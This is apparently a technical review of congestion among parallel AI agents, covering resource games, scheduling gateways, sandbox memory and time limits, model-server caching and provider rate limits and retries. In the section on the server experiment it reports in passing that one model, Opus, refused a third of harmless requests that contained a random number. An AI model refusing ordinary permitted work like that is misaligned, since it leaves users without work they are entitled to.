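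Synchrony also matters less when demand is high. If four agents always act together and each uses the resource in a share p of rounds, they overload it in that same share of rounds. At p = 0.5, moving from independence to lockstep raises the overload rate from 31% to 50%. At p = 0.74, the same move raises the rate only from 72% to 74%. Above about p = 0.77, it lowers the rate, because agents in lockstep also stay away together.

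The published request rates fit the high-demand explanation fairly well. Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents into three groups by behaviour. The largest group, with 48% of the agents, requested the resource in 84.5% of rounds on average. The other two groups averaged 58.6% and 20.0%, and the average over all agents was about 62%. Mori and Johnson call these groups "tribes", but the agents could not communicate, and the groups come from statistically clustering agents from separate runs.

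The overload figures for the four-agent runs with larger models seem inconsistent. Of the 20 agents in these runs, 19 belong to the middle group, whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, and each overload involved at least three of the four agents, the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Either the 20.6% and 72.5% figures describe different runs or one of them is wrong. This leaves some doubt about the headline result and about how often the larger models used the resource.

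The correlations between agents' choices are more direct evidence against synchrony. For each population, Mori and Johnson calculate an "effective diversity", the square of the number of agents divided by the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of agents, counting each agent's correlation of 1 with itself. For three agents it is 3 if their choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The four populations with a single personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98. The control group of fair coin flips, which are independent by design, scored 2.80, so the models' measured choices were less correlated than the coin flips.

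Mori and Johnson caution that a high score doesn't mean useful diversity. If three optimists each go about nine times in ten, their few absences may be unrelated even though they behave in practically the same way. That is a fair point, but it means the agents were alike in how often they went, and this similarity caused the 89% overload. Similar models can cause congestion in this way too, and jitter does not fix it.

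The payoff rule encourages high demand. An agent that goes wins when at most one of the other three goes, while an agent that stays wins only when all three go. When exactly two go, it loses either way. If each of the others goes with probability p, the two choices are equally good at p ≈ 0.65. Four agents that all go at that rate overload the resource in about 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. If the same three agents go in every round and the fourth never does, the resource is always overloaded, yet none of the three would score better by staying.

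Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the policy that gives players the best scores can differ from the safest one. In their example with three agents and a capacity of one, the random policy that produces the most winners overloads the resource half the time. The coin flips matched to capacity are therefore a demanding standard for agents whose prompt tells them to pursue their own score.

### Randomness outside the model

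For shared infrastructure, Mori and Johnson recommend that language models set the policy, such as the probability of requesting or the priority of different users, while ordinary code makes the random draw. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) supports this, noting that agents steered by prompts alone struggle to follow strategies that require random choice.

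However, the suggested probability of C/N scales badly. With 1,000 agents and room for 500, average demand equals capacity, so independent agents exceed it in about 49% of rounds, although usually by only a dozen or so requests. A probability of 0.45 would cut this to less than one round in 1,000 but leave a tenth of the capacity idle on average. Mori and Johnson mention this trade-off between overload and waste. Setting either probability also requires knowing the number of agents. The experimenters supplied that number, but the 200 agents at one rate limiter couldn't see it.

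A month later, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, took the decision away from the model altogether. He used seven agents built on six very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, meant to resemble software running on a device without a reliable connection. Each model reads recent attendance as a string of digits and predicts the next one. Outside code converts the prediction into a probability f that there will be room. It combines f with the agent's disposition d, a number between 0 (always defy the forecast) and 1 (always follow it), and flips a coin that comes up "go" with probability

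d f + (1 − d)(1 − f)

In the more elaborate versions, the code also adjusts d during the game and groups agents with similar dispositions into tribes. Johnson ran 20 repetitions of 500 rounds for each capacity from one to six. The versions with different models and learning did best when the capacity was at least four, and worst or nearly worst when it was lower. When the capacity was one, the version with tribes overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps, with the turning point near one half.

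The formula may explain much of that turning point. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average 0.5. If the models' forecasts agree, the average probability of going is then one half at any capacity, which gives an average of 3.5 requests per round. Seven models that each went independently with probability one half would overload a single place in 94% of rounds and six places in fewer than 1%. This account is only rough because the dispositions change during the game, but it doesn't assume that the models form tribes.

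Johnson's simplest population, which did best under scarcity, contains no language model in practice. He computes its result from coin flips with probability C/N, which gives an overload rate of 26% for a single place. His advice to use identical cheap software when resources are scarce therefore assumes that someone has set that probability correctly. He cites the game with larger models as confirmation that bigger models do worse, but that comparison is confounded in the way he and Mori described.

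### Agents that talk, and a bar that sets prices

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, moved the game into a simulated space. Twenty GPT-4o agents walk one step at a time on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. The bar becomes uncomfortable when 12 or more agents are inside. Agents can send short messages to others nearby and keep a short memory. The prompt describes their surroundings and, for agents inside the bar, whether it is comfortable, but it gives them no task.

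In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance rose and then settled slightly above the threshold. Agents inside chose to stay put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who had been inside longest were the most likely to remain. Some agents developed individual habits, and one repeatedly left to make room for others.

Agents outside stayed put in 39.0% of steps when the bar wasn't crowded and in 81.2% when it was. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for a place. But agents outside don't learn from the prompt whether the bar is crowded, and they can't exchange messages with agents inside. The difference may arise partly because the agents still outside late in a run are the less eager ones.

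The steady attendance is also easier to reach here than in the original game, because agents have to walk to the bar and can't all arrive in one step, and those already inside stay until they walk out. The setting is more like a service with long sessions, where crowding builds gradually, than one that receives a burst of separate requests. Takata and colleagues didn't compare the agents with a random baseline.

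In the version by Polenakis and colleagues, players who go to the bar see some of the others there, and players who stay at home learn nothing. Players therefore learn only from the nights they went, which the researchers note may bias their estimate of how busy the bar usually is. A real agent is in a similar position if it learns about congestion only from its own refused calls. The bar is also a player. It forecasts attendance and offers discounts to fill quiet nights, or withdraws them when it expects a crowd.

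The paper is purely theoretical, with no language-model agents, simulations or numerical results, and it explicitly assumes, without proof, that the two sides' learning will converge. It does point out that the owner of a resource can react to demand, which the experiments mostly ignore.

Its review of older games shows how much the rule for handling excess demand matters. In the Kolkata restaurant problem, N customers choose among N restaurants with one seat each, and customers who pick the same restaurant all go unserved. Random choice fills about 37% of the seats. If each restaurant instead served one of the customers who turned up, as a rate limiter would, random choice would fill about 63%.

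### Newer models and shared signals

A group at the University of Tokyo has tested more recent models in games that distinguish synchronized choices from high demand. The agents choose between two alternatives, so crowding on one leaves the other idle.

In the first game, from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents each choose one of two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. Travel time on a road is 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on it. If the agents split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes. If each agent chooses by a fair coin flip, the average is 60.8 minutes. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without its reasoning mode.

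| Information given each round | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own past roads and times | 96 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

When agents saw only their own history, nearly all of them switched roads together every round, so each road got its share of traffic over time but not in any one round. Mori and Johnson suspected this synchrony, and it appeared without a public announcement. When agents were given the tip and warning, about 96% settled on one road, leaving the other nearly empty. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of an extended run.

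The effect varied between models. The warning also added time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only three to five minutes, and neither got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason reduced the time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even with the tip alone, at 92 minutes. Reasoning therefore did not always help, and these results fit poorly with a general rule that more capable models crowd more.

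Ezaki and colleagues also had 240 people play in groups of 20. They averaged 62 minutes with the numerical reports and with the warning. People differed widely and consistently in whether they followed the tip, while the agents hardly differed. All the agents' prompts asked them to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess the crowd.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. Travel times were the lowest in that series when 12 of the 50 agents were warned and the rest were given numerical reports. The choices of agents who followed the reports partly offset those of agents who avoided the recommended road.

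The format of the information agents receive can also affect whether they synchronise. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle chose to advance, stay or move back after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronised when the description used numerical summaries but never when it used histograms. Claude agents did the opposite when the influence between agents was strong. Programmers usually set this format in the harness, so what looks like a model's tendency to synchronise depends partly on a software choice.

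### A direct test of synchrony

The group's latest experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), comes closest to a real service. Each of 16 agents has one job to complete before a deadline. In each round, an agent chooses server A, server B or waiting. If a server receives more jobs than it has capacity for, it picks at random which to accept, and agents whose jobs are refused can try again in the next round if there is one. The models include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three cheaper ones.

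In a control without any failure, server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. When GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received, all 16 agents in each of the 12 groups went to A. The ten that A refused all moved to B, and the eight that B refused all went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the experimenters hid the counts.

The main tests concern a server that has recovered while its status report still lists it as down. At the last decision, nine jobs remain, and server A has room for six and server B for two, so the best split completes eight. If nine agents each chose A independently with the best possible probability, about 0.74, and B otherwise, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. After the experimenters showed the agents a record of a successful request at A, four of the five models sent practically every job there and completed about six.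 Sol and Opus were among these four even though they used reasoning. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.9.

All nine agents had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so Ezaki and colleagues treated each answer as an independent draw from the same probabilities. Where choices varied, predictions made this way missed the average number of completed jobs by only 0.056. The agents could therefore crowd A without following one another, because each was almost certain to choose it.

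To separate the average request rate from synchrony, Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number with no instructions for using it. The nine agents in a group all received the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. Overall, the two conditions used the same set of numbers and prompts.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
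| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones, so average demand was almost the same and the extra completed jobs came from spreading the choices within each group. Mori and Johnson's design didn't allow this comparison, which shows that synchrony alone can waste capacity, at least when one round decides the outcome. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents one more round, the refused jobs got through and the crowding at A didn't reduce the number of jobs completed.

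The remedy didn't work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever number it received, Luna barely changed, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. When the prompt told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and let the others choose freely, Haiku's groups completed 7.33 jobs instead of 6.00, but Luna's completed 5.25 instead of 6.25, because many of the agents that could choose freely also chose B.

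Having a program draw the random number and pick the server would avoid this dependence on the model, in line with Mori and Johnson's advice. Even with perfect obedience to random assignment, the agents completed only 7.46 jobs on average, because the number sent to each server varied by chance. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that sees all pending jobs and assigns them one by one. They propose testing an AI in that role against a simple scheduler based on capacity.

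## Parallel coding agents on one API key and on one machine

Ezaki and colleagues suggested a coordinator that sees all pending jobs and assigns them one by one. Coding agents that share an account at a model provider can already have something similar. All their calls carry the same API key, a secret string that identifies the account, so a single program can collect them and decide when to send each one. The scheduling gateway HIVEMIND works this way, and its developers built it after an incident of their own.

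### Eleven agents, three deaths

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started eleven Claude Code agents at once to write scripts that demonstrate security flaws. The agents shared one Anthropic key and one network proxy, a server that relayed their traffic to the provider. Eight agents finished. Two failed when their connections dropped, and one failed on an HTTP 502, the error an intermediate server returns when it gets no valid response from the server behind it. The three failures wasted about 135,000 tokens, roughly 45,000 per agent, and 15 minutes. The tokens cost about two dollars at the Opus price that Agyemang and colleagues quote, but an agent that fails also loses its context and may leave half-finished changes in the files.

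None of the three errors was a 429, so they don't show that the agents had reached Anthropic's limits. They could also have come from the network proxy that all eleven agents shared.

Agyemang and colleagues say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all eleven. This would have spread the starts over 50 seconds, so agents that work for several minutes would still have overlapped most of the time. Judging by the tokens they had used, the three agents that died had probably made several calls first, so a stagger would have helped only if the agents were still sending their calls in step when those three died. Agyemang and colleagues also say that the surviving agents happened to space out their requests, but give no request times to support this.

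### What the gateway does

HIVEMIND runs on the developer's machine. The agents send their calls to a local address, and the gateway forwards them to the provider, so nobody has to change the agents' code. Agyemang and colleagues list five scheduling mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Admission control | Caps the number of calls in progress, by default at five for Anthropic, and makes the others wait |
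| Rate-limit tracking | Counts calls and tokens over the last minute, reads the remaining allowance from the provider's replies, and pauses agents before it runs out |
| Backpressure | Raises the cap slowly while replies are quick and halves it after an error or when replies slow down; a circuit breaker refuses all calls for ten seconds if half of the recent ones failed |
| Token budgets | Warns an agent at 85% of its token allowance, then saves its state and stops it at 100% |
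| Priority queue | Starts urgent tasks first, then cheap ones, then old ones, and holds back tasks that depend on unfinished work |

The mechanism that mattered most in their tests, central retry, in which the gateway itself resends failed calls, is not among the five. The wait before retry k, counting from zero, is

d_k = min(d_max, d_base · 2^k + U(0, d_base))

where U(0, d_base) is a random number between zero and the base delay. The random part never exceeds one base delay. By the fourth retry, all clients wait between eight and nine base delays, whereas full jitter would spread them between zero and eight. This matters less in a central gateway, because retries that come due together still have to pass through the admission queue.

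The circuit breaker partly undermines the central retry. While it is open, the gateway returns an error for new calls instead of holding them, and an agent without its own retry code would fail on that error.

### Seven simulated scenarios

Agyemang and colleagues tested HIVEMIND against a simulated provider with adjustable rate limits, delays and error rates. Each simulated agent makes a series of calls and stops at the first error that reaches it.

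| Scenario | Calls allowed per minute | Calls that fail at random | Agents lost without HIVEMIND | Agents lost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 agents | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 agents | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 10 agents, sudden delays | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, modelled on the incident | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
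| 20 agents, tight limit | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

The jump from no losses at five agents to total loss at ten may follow directly from the rules. Suppose each agent makes ten calls and the limiter counts calls per minute. Five agents make 50 calls, exactly the limit. If ten agents run at the same pace, they reach the limit after five calls each, then every agent's next call gets a 429 and all ten fail.

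The simulated version of the incident is a weak test of running agents in parallel. If 13% of calls fail at random, an agent that makes ten calls has a 0.87^10, or about 25%, chance of finishing without an error. The random errors alone would then stop about three quarters of the agents, even if they ran one after another. Without the gateway, the simulation lost 73% of its agents, whereas the real incident lost 27%.

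An agent that dies stops sending requests, so the load on the simulated provider falls as failures mount, whereas in a retry storm it rises. The runs without HIVEMIND therefore show what happens to agents that never retry, but not the damage done by agents that retry too much.

Clients such as OpenAI's Python library and Claude Code often retry failed calls, and ordinary retries would be enough to handle random errors without a central coordinator. If a client makes up to four attempts and each has an independent 13% chance of failing, only about 3 calls in 10,000 fail on every attempt, and the average call takes 1.15 attempts.

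Retries in each agent would work less well against an exhausted rate limit. If the limiter counts calls over the last minute, a client may have to wait most of a minute before it can call again. Code that waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds gives up after seven seconds, whether or not other agents retry at the same moment. Agyemang and colleagues favor central retry for a different reason, arguing that independent retries would arrive together and hit the limit again. Their argument is plausible, as the example of 200 agents at one limiter showed, but they didn't test it by running agents that each had their own retry code.

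### Which part of the gateway matters

Agyemang and colleagues then repeated the eleven-agent scenario with parts of HIVEMIND switched off.

| Version | Agents lost, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 |
| No admission control | 0 |
| No rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| No backpressure | 1 |
| No retry | 7 |
| Admission control alone | 9 |

The HIVEMIND paper concludes that central retry matters most and, surprisingly, that admission control is not enough by itself. But the complete system lost no agents in this series and two agents (18%) in the main test of the same scenario, so differences of one or two agents can be chance. Eight agents died without HIVEMIND, so the versions that lost seven and nine did roughly as badly as having no gateway.

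The effect of retry is much larger than this noise, but it would be expected in this scenario, because when many calls fail at random, resending them helps and limiting how many run at once does not. The parts might rank differently if all the errors came from the rate limit. Agyemang and colleagues also didn't test retry alone, so the results don't show what the queue adds to it.

Agyemang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in the two scenarios with random errors to errors that used up the allowed retries. But HIVEMIND also lost 10% of its agents in the scenarios with ten and twenty agents and no random errors, and they don't explain why. The circuit breaker's refusals are one possible cause.

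Runs in which more agents survive also take longer. If 50 agents make ten calls each under a limit of 50 calls a minute, the last calls can't go out until nine minutes after the first. Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs without the gateway finish sooner only because most agents die early.

HIVEMIND's developers also ran ten real clients against two local model servers, with a small Qwen model on each. All the agents finished, with or without HIVEMIND, because these servers queue calls instead of refusing them. The gateway added less than three milliseconds per call. In an earlier run, one agent failed when its connection dropped, so the developers made the gateway retry after that error. They haven't yet tested HIVEMIND at scale against a commercial provider. It also runs on a single machine, so it can't coordinate agents on other machines that use the same key.

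Ordinary retries don't always suffice for real agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up existing programs, reports 215 runs that ended in an API failure after using up their retries and 768 that received a score. The figures don't show whether parallel agents caused these failures or the provider was having trouble for other reasons.

### Memory limits and time limits

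Operators usually run each coding agent's commands in a container or sandbox, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processors. If a container exceeds its memory limit, the operating system kills the container or one of its processes.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how such limits affected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's engineers had set this amount as both the guaranteed share and the hard limit, so a container was killed if it exceeded its recommended memory even for a moment. They compared six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model and harness.

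Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. Scores rose by six points overall. Up to three times the recommendation, they changed no more than chance would explain, since most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that point and no limit, scores rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because the additional memory let agents use solutions that the limit had ruled out.

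One task required fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first installed a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others programmed the mathematics with Python's standard library and stayed within the memory limit. The failures therefore depended on both the limit, which people had set in advance, and the AI model's choice of method.

These failures are not congestion in the strict sense, but they result from limits that operators set so that agents can share machines. A limit that is too low kills agents even when the machine has plenty of free memory.

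Anthropic reported that raising memory to five times the baseline improved scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by only 1.54 points. Its engineers tested 227 problems ten times each. A difference this small would be hard to see in a single run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run picked.

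Delays can make an agent fail a task that has a time limit. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran agents on Terminal-Bench 2 with up to ten tasks at once. They found in their logs that slow model calls, timeouts and retries used up the time allowed for a task. Tasks on the same machine also shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. So even a successful retry can cause a failure if the agent later runs out of time.

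Gupta and colleagues didn't measure these effects separately, but they removed the memory and time limits together and reported a gain of roughly 5 to 10 points. Their figures for the 13 models they ran with and without the limits give an average gain of 5.6 points, ranging from 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1%. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time.

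A timeout isn't necessarily a sign of congestion. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code, although the harnesses ran different models. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than a simpler one, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, and they conclude that Terminus-2, the slower harness, had mainly lacked time.

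The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to calibrate version 4.0, and gave every task an eight-hour limit. They report that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. However, in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 3.8% of runs reached a five-hour limit. Those runs scored 20.7 on average, compared with 33.2 for the others, partly because harder tasks reached the limit more often.

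Benchmarks also differ in which failures they count against the agent. *Accelerate Bench* counts timeouts and out-of-memory kills but replaces runs that ended in API errors. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, including those caused by infrastructure. If a crowded machine slows an agent until it times out, both methods score the run as if the model had been unable to solve the task.

### Agents that share a machine

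Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 runs in which Claude Code worked on software repairs, using either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents used on average only 13% of one processor core with Haiku and 8% with GLM. Memory was the tighter constraint. The harness alone needed about 185 megabytes, but commands such as test runs raised this to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264.

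Because of these bursts, operators must choose between wasted memory and crashes. If they reserve 2 to 4 gigabytes per agent, a machine with 128 gigabytes holds 32 to 64 agents and most of its memory stays idle. If they reserve the average, a test run can crash the agent. A restarted agent loses its context and may choose a different solution. Starting the container and the harness took 31% to 48% of total task time.

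Sharing memory works well if the agents' bursts are independent. Suppose 200 agents run on that machine and each needs 4 gigabytes for 2% of the time and 185 megabytes otherwise. Their harnesses use 37 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 23 bursts at once. On average four agents burst at any moment, and 23 would practically never do so together by chance. But if a timer starts all 200 and they run the same tests at the same point in the task, most of the bursts could overlap, as requests do in a thundering herd.

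The size of a memory burst depends on which command the model chooses. With Haiku, the spike stayed below 518 megabytes in 95% of test executions and averaged 13.5 megabytes for Git operations. In 85% of the runs with Haiku and 97% of those with GLM, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. These repetitions took up 7% of the running time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. Memory that earlier repetitions had not released also built up, reaching 502 megabytes in the worst case. Zheng, Yang and colleagues call these repetitions retries, but they differ from a client library's retries because the model requests each one.

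The proposed remedy is a controller inside the operating system that slows down less important agents when memory runs short, instead of killing them. A small test replayed recorded memory traces from three agents at 50 times normal speed. Together the agents needed 1,233 megabytes, but the system had only 1,100. Without the controller, the system killed one agent, while with it all three finished and the most important one took only 2.8% longer.

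### Contention that changes the result

An agent can also finish its work on a crowded machine but get the wrong answer. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which agents measure how fast programs run. If another agent takes some of the processor time, the program seems slower than it is, and the agent measuring it may discard a good solution.

Model calls have become cheaper while machines have not, so the incentive to run more agents on each machine is growing. In a test by Li and colleagues, processors and memory accounted for 16% of the total cost of running GPT-6 Sol and 74% for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

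Researchers compared schedulers on a machine with 56 cores and 112 gigabytes of memory available to the agents. In one set of tasks, each agent was entitled to 8 cores and 16 gigabytes, so a scheduler that reserves the full amount can run only seven agents at once. A common alternative, overcommitment, starts a new agent whenever measured use is below a threshold. Agents waiting for a model's reply use almost nothing, so measured use understates what they will need when they resume work. In a run of scientific tasks, a scheduler with a threshold of 80% admitted the whole workload within an hour, and the processors then ran at 100% for the next hour.

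The TideSand scheduler starts agents freely but controls each command. The agents' model calls pass through a proxy, and when the model replies with a request for a heavy command, the proxy delays the reply until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, the model seems slow. The scheduler estimates each command's needs from the agent's last few commands. In rare cases, it stops a command and runs it again later.

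A scheduler can cause a herd if it relies only on measured load. A newly started command takes a while to affect that measurement, so the scheduler could release many commands into the same free capacity. TideSand therefore also counts as used the capacity it has allotted to commands released in the last ten seconds.

Li and colleagues recorded agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then replayed the same model replies under each scheduler while actually running the commands. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservation, and the commands ran at roughly their normal speed. Li and colleagues also rebuilt the *AgentCgroup* controller in their system. It slows agents down to keep them running, but this distorts their measurements. Only 52% to 84% of the longer commands finished within 10% of their reference time.

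The clearest result comes from scoring the same finished programs under different schedulers. Compared with full reservation, overcommitment changed the score by an average of +77% (standard deviation 278%) across 32 tasks, while TideSand changed it by −4% (standard deviation 14%). A second run with full reservation differed from the first by +1%. Since the programs were identical, the model's decisions can't explain the differences.

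Replays can't show how a live agent would react to the crowding. If a command times out, the model may run it again while the first copy is still using the processor, as it can in Joshi's harness. That would be a retry loop inside the machine, with the model doing the resending. Holding back replies takes time, so a scheduler like TideSand needs generous time limits to avoid replacing distorted results with timeouts.

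### Agents that share a model server

Parallel agents can also crowd each other on model servers that organisations run themselves. The server keeps the processed form of each conversation, called the KV cache, in the memory of its graphics processors, so that the next call needs to process only the new text. While one agent runs a command, the server may delete its cache to make room for another agent. The server then has to process the whole conversation again on the first agent's next call. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports that this raised the time per request by up to 7.14 times when many agents ran in parallel, in tests of GLM 4.6 on two machines with eight graphics processors each.

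Congestion can begin in the middle of a run even if no agents are added, because every conversation keeps growing. *CONCUR* (2026) calls this "middle-phase thrashing" and proposes limiting the number of active agents according to congestion, much as TCP adjusts its sending rate.

Reprocessing old conversations can overload a server even if clients send each call only once, because the work per call multiplies. A count of requests would miss this overload. Reprocessing also makes the safe limit that Huang and colleagues worked out for retries less reliable, because that limit assumes a service's capacity doesn't shrink under stress. A server that keeps reprocessing has less capacity left for new text just when demand is highest. As with backoff, agents that wait for each reply limit the damage, because they send fewer calls to a slow server.

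## How often model providers refuse calls, and what client software does next

Crowding slows replies for organisations that run their own model servers. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more often have calls refused, because these providers limit how much each customer can use. Rules in the customer's client software determine whether and how soon it resends a refused call.

### What the providers count

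According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits each customer organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. It enforces these limits with token buckets, and most models have separate limits. An organisation's agents share these limits, so one team's batch job can use up the capacity another team's agents need. An organisation can guard against this by setting lower limits for its workspaces, the subdivisions of its account.

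On the lowest standard tier, the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, two million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Using all 4,000 requests would leave an average of 500 input tokens for each. An agent's call usually needs much more than that because it includes the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, so agents tend to reach the token limit before the request limit.

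Anthropic's default limits don't count input read from the cache of earlier calls. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, the limit of two million input tokens a minute lets through ten million. An agent that then loses its cache uses up the allowance five times as fast with the same number of calls.

OpenAI limits requests and tokens for the organisation and for each project within it. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a call uses up the larger of its estimated size and the maximum reply length the caller has set. If the limit is 150,000 tokens a minute, a harness that allows 30,000 for every reply can make only five calls a minute, even if the replies average 500 tokens. Anthropic counts only the output the model actually produces, so the same harness could hit a limit at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

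Google says its Gemini API sets rate limits per project, not per key, so giving each agent its own key in the same project doesn't raise the allowance. Google also limits requests per day and, for some accounts, spending in a ten-minute period. The spending limit is $10 on the lowest paid tier.

Providers can enforce per-minute limits over shorter periods. Anthropic gives the example of 60 requests a minute enforced as one a second, as does OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. Under that rule, if eleven agents each send a request in the same second, ten could be refused, even though eleven requests are far below the limit of 60 a minute.

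### Refusals that have other causes

Customers can also get a 429 because their traffic grew too quickly. Anthropic caps an organisation's tokens per minute at its recent peak plus a fixed step, up to the ordinary limit. OpenAI recommends that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half.

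Because of these ramp limits, a timer that starts hundreds of agents at once (a thundering herd) can cause refusals even if the organisation has used only a fraction of its quota. Anthropic advises customers to start scheduled jobs at a low rate and spread out the requests.

Sometimes a provider is short of capacity because of demand from all its customers. Anthropic then returns status 529, according to its *HTTP errors*, while OpenAI returns 503. Google Cloud, which sells the Gemini models to businesses, returns 429. On its standard plan, calls get priority up to a threshold set by the customer's usage tier, and calls above it still go through if there is spare capacity. A 429 on this plan indicates "temporary high contention for a specific shared resource", according to Google Cloud, and doesn't mean that the customer has reached a fixed quota.

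| Reason for the refusal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud, standard plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer exceeds its limit | 429 | 429 | No fixed limit |
| The customer's traffic rises too fast | 429 | 429 | 429 possible |
| All customers together exceed capacity | 529 | 503 | 429 |

Anthropic and OpenAI also return 429 to customers who have reached a monthly spending limit, and OpenAI returns it to those who have run out of prepaid credit. So a count of 429s can include refusals caused by an organisation's own traffic, other customers' traffic and billing limits, in proportions that depend on the provider.

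### What the server tells the client

Anthropic omits the retry-after value from some 429 responses, including all those caused by its monthly spending cap. When a client hits that cap, automatic retries keep failing until access resumes, which may take weeks. OpenAI advises clients to treat the retry-after value as a minimum wait and to add jitter.

When the Gemini API refuses a call, the body of the error message can include a retry delay. Google's *RetryInfo* defines this as the least time a client should wait, and recommends longer waits if further attempts fail. The delay can be too short to help. In *429 errors despite waiting after `retryDelay`*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the error message gave a delay of one second although the developer had used up a daily quota of 250 requests. Daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific time, so a client that followed the suggested delay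 would have kept failing until then.

OpenAI also counts unsuccessful requests toward the per-minute limit, so retries after a burst of 429s could cause more 429s. OpenAI doesn't specify exactly how it counts them. If its limiter counted every attempt over the past minute, clients that together kept sending more than the limit would get nothing through.

### Default retries in client libraries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish client libraries that retry automatically. OpenAI's Python library makes up to three attempts, retrying after lost connections, timeouts, 429s and server errors, according to Mintlify, a documentation platform. OpenAI's code sets the first wait at half a second and the longest at eight seconds. Google's Python library retries up to four times and first waits about one second, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* and Google's *Troubleshooting guide*.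 Agent frameworks, which supply ready-made harness code, can add their own retries. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies* describes a default of six attempts, with waits starting at four seconds.

| Client software | Attempts per call | Waits between attempts | Total wait before giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python library | 3 | 0.5 and 1 second | 1.5 seconds |
| Google's Python library | 5 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
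| Strands Agents | 6 | 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds | 124 seconds |

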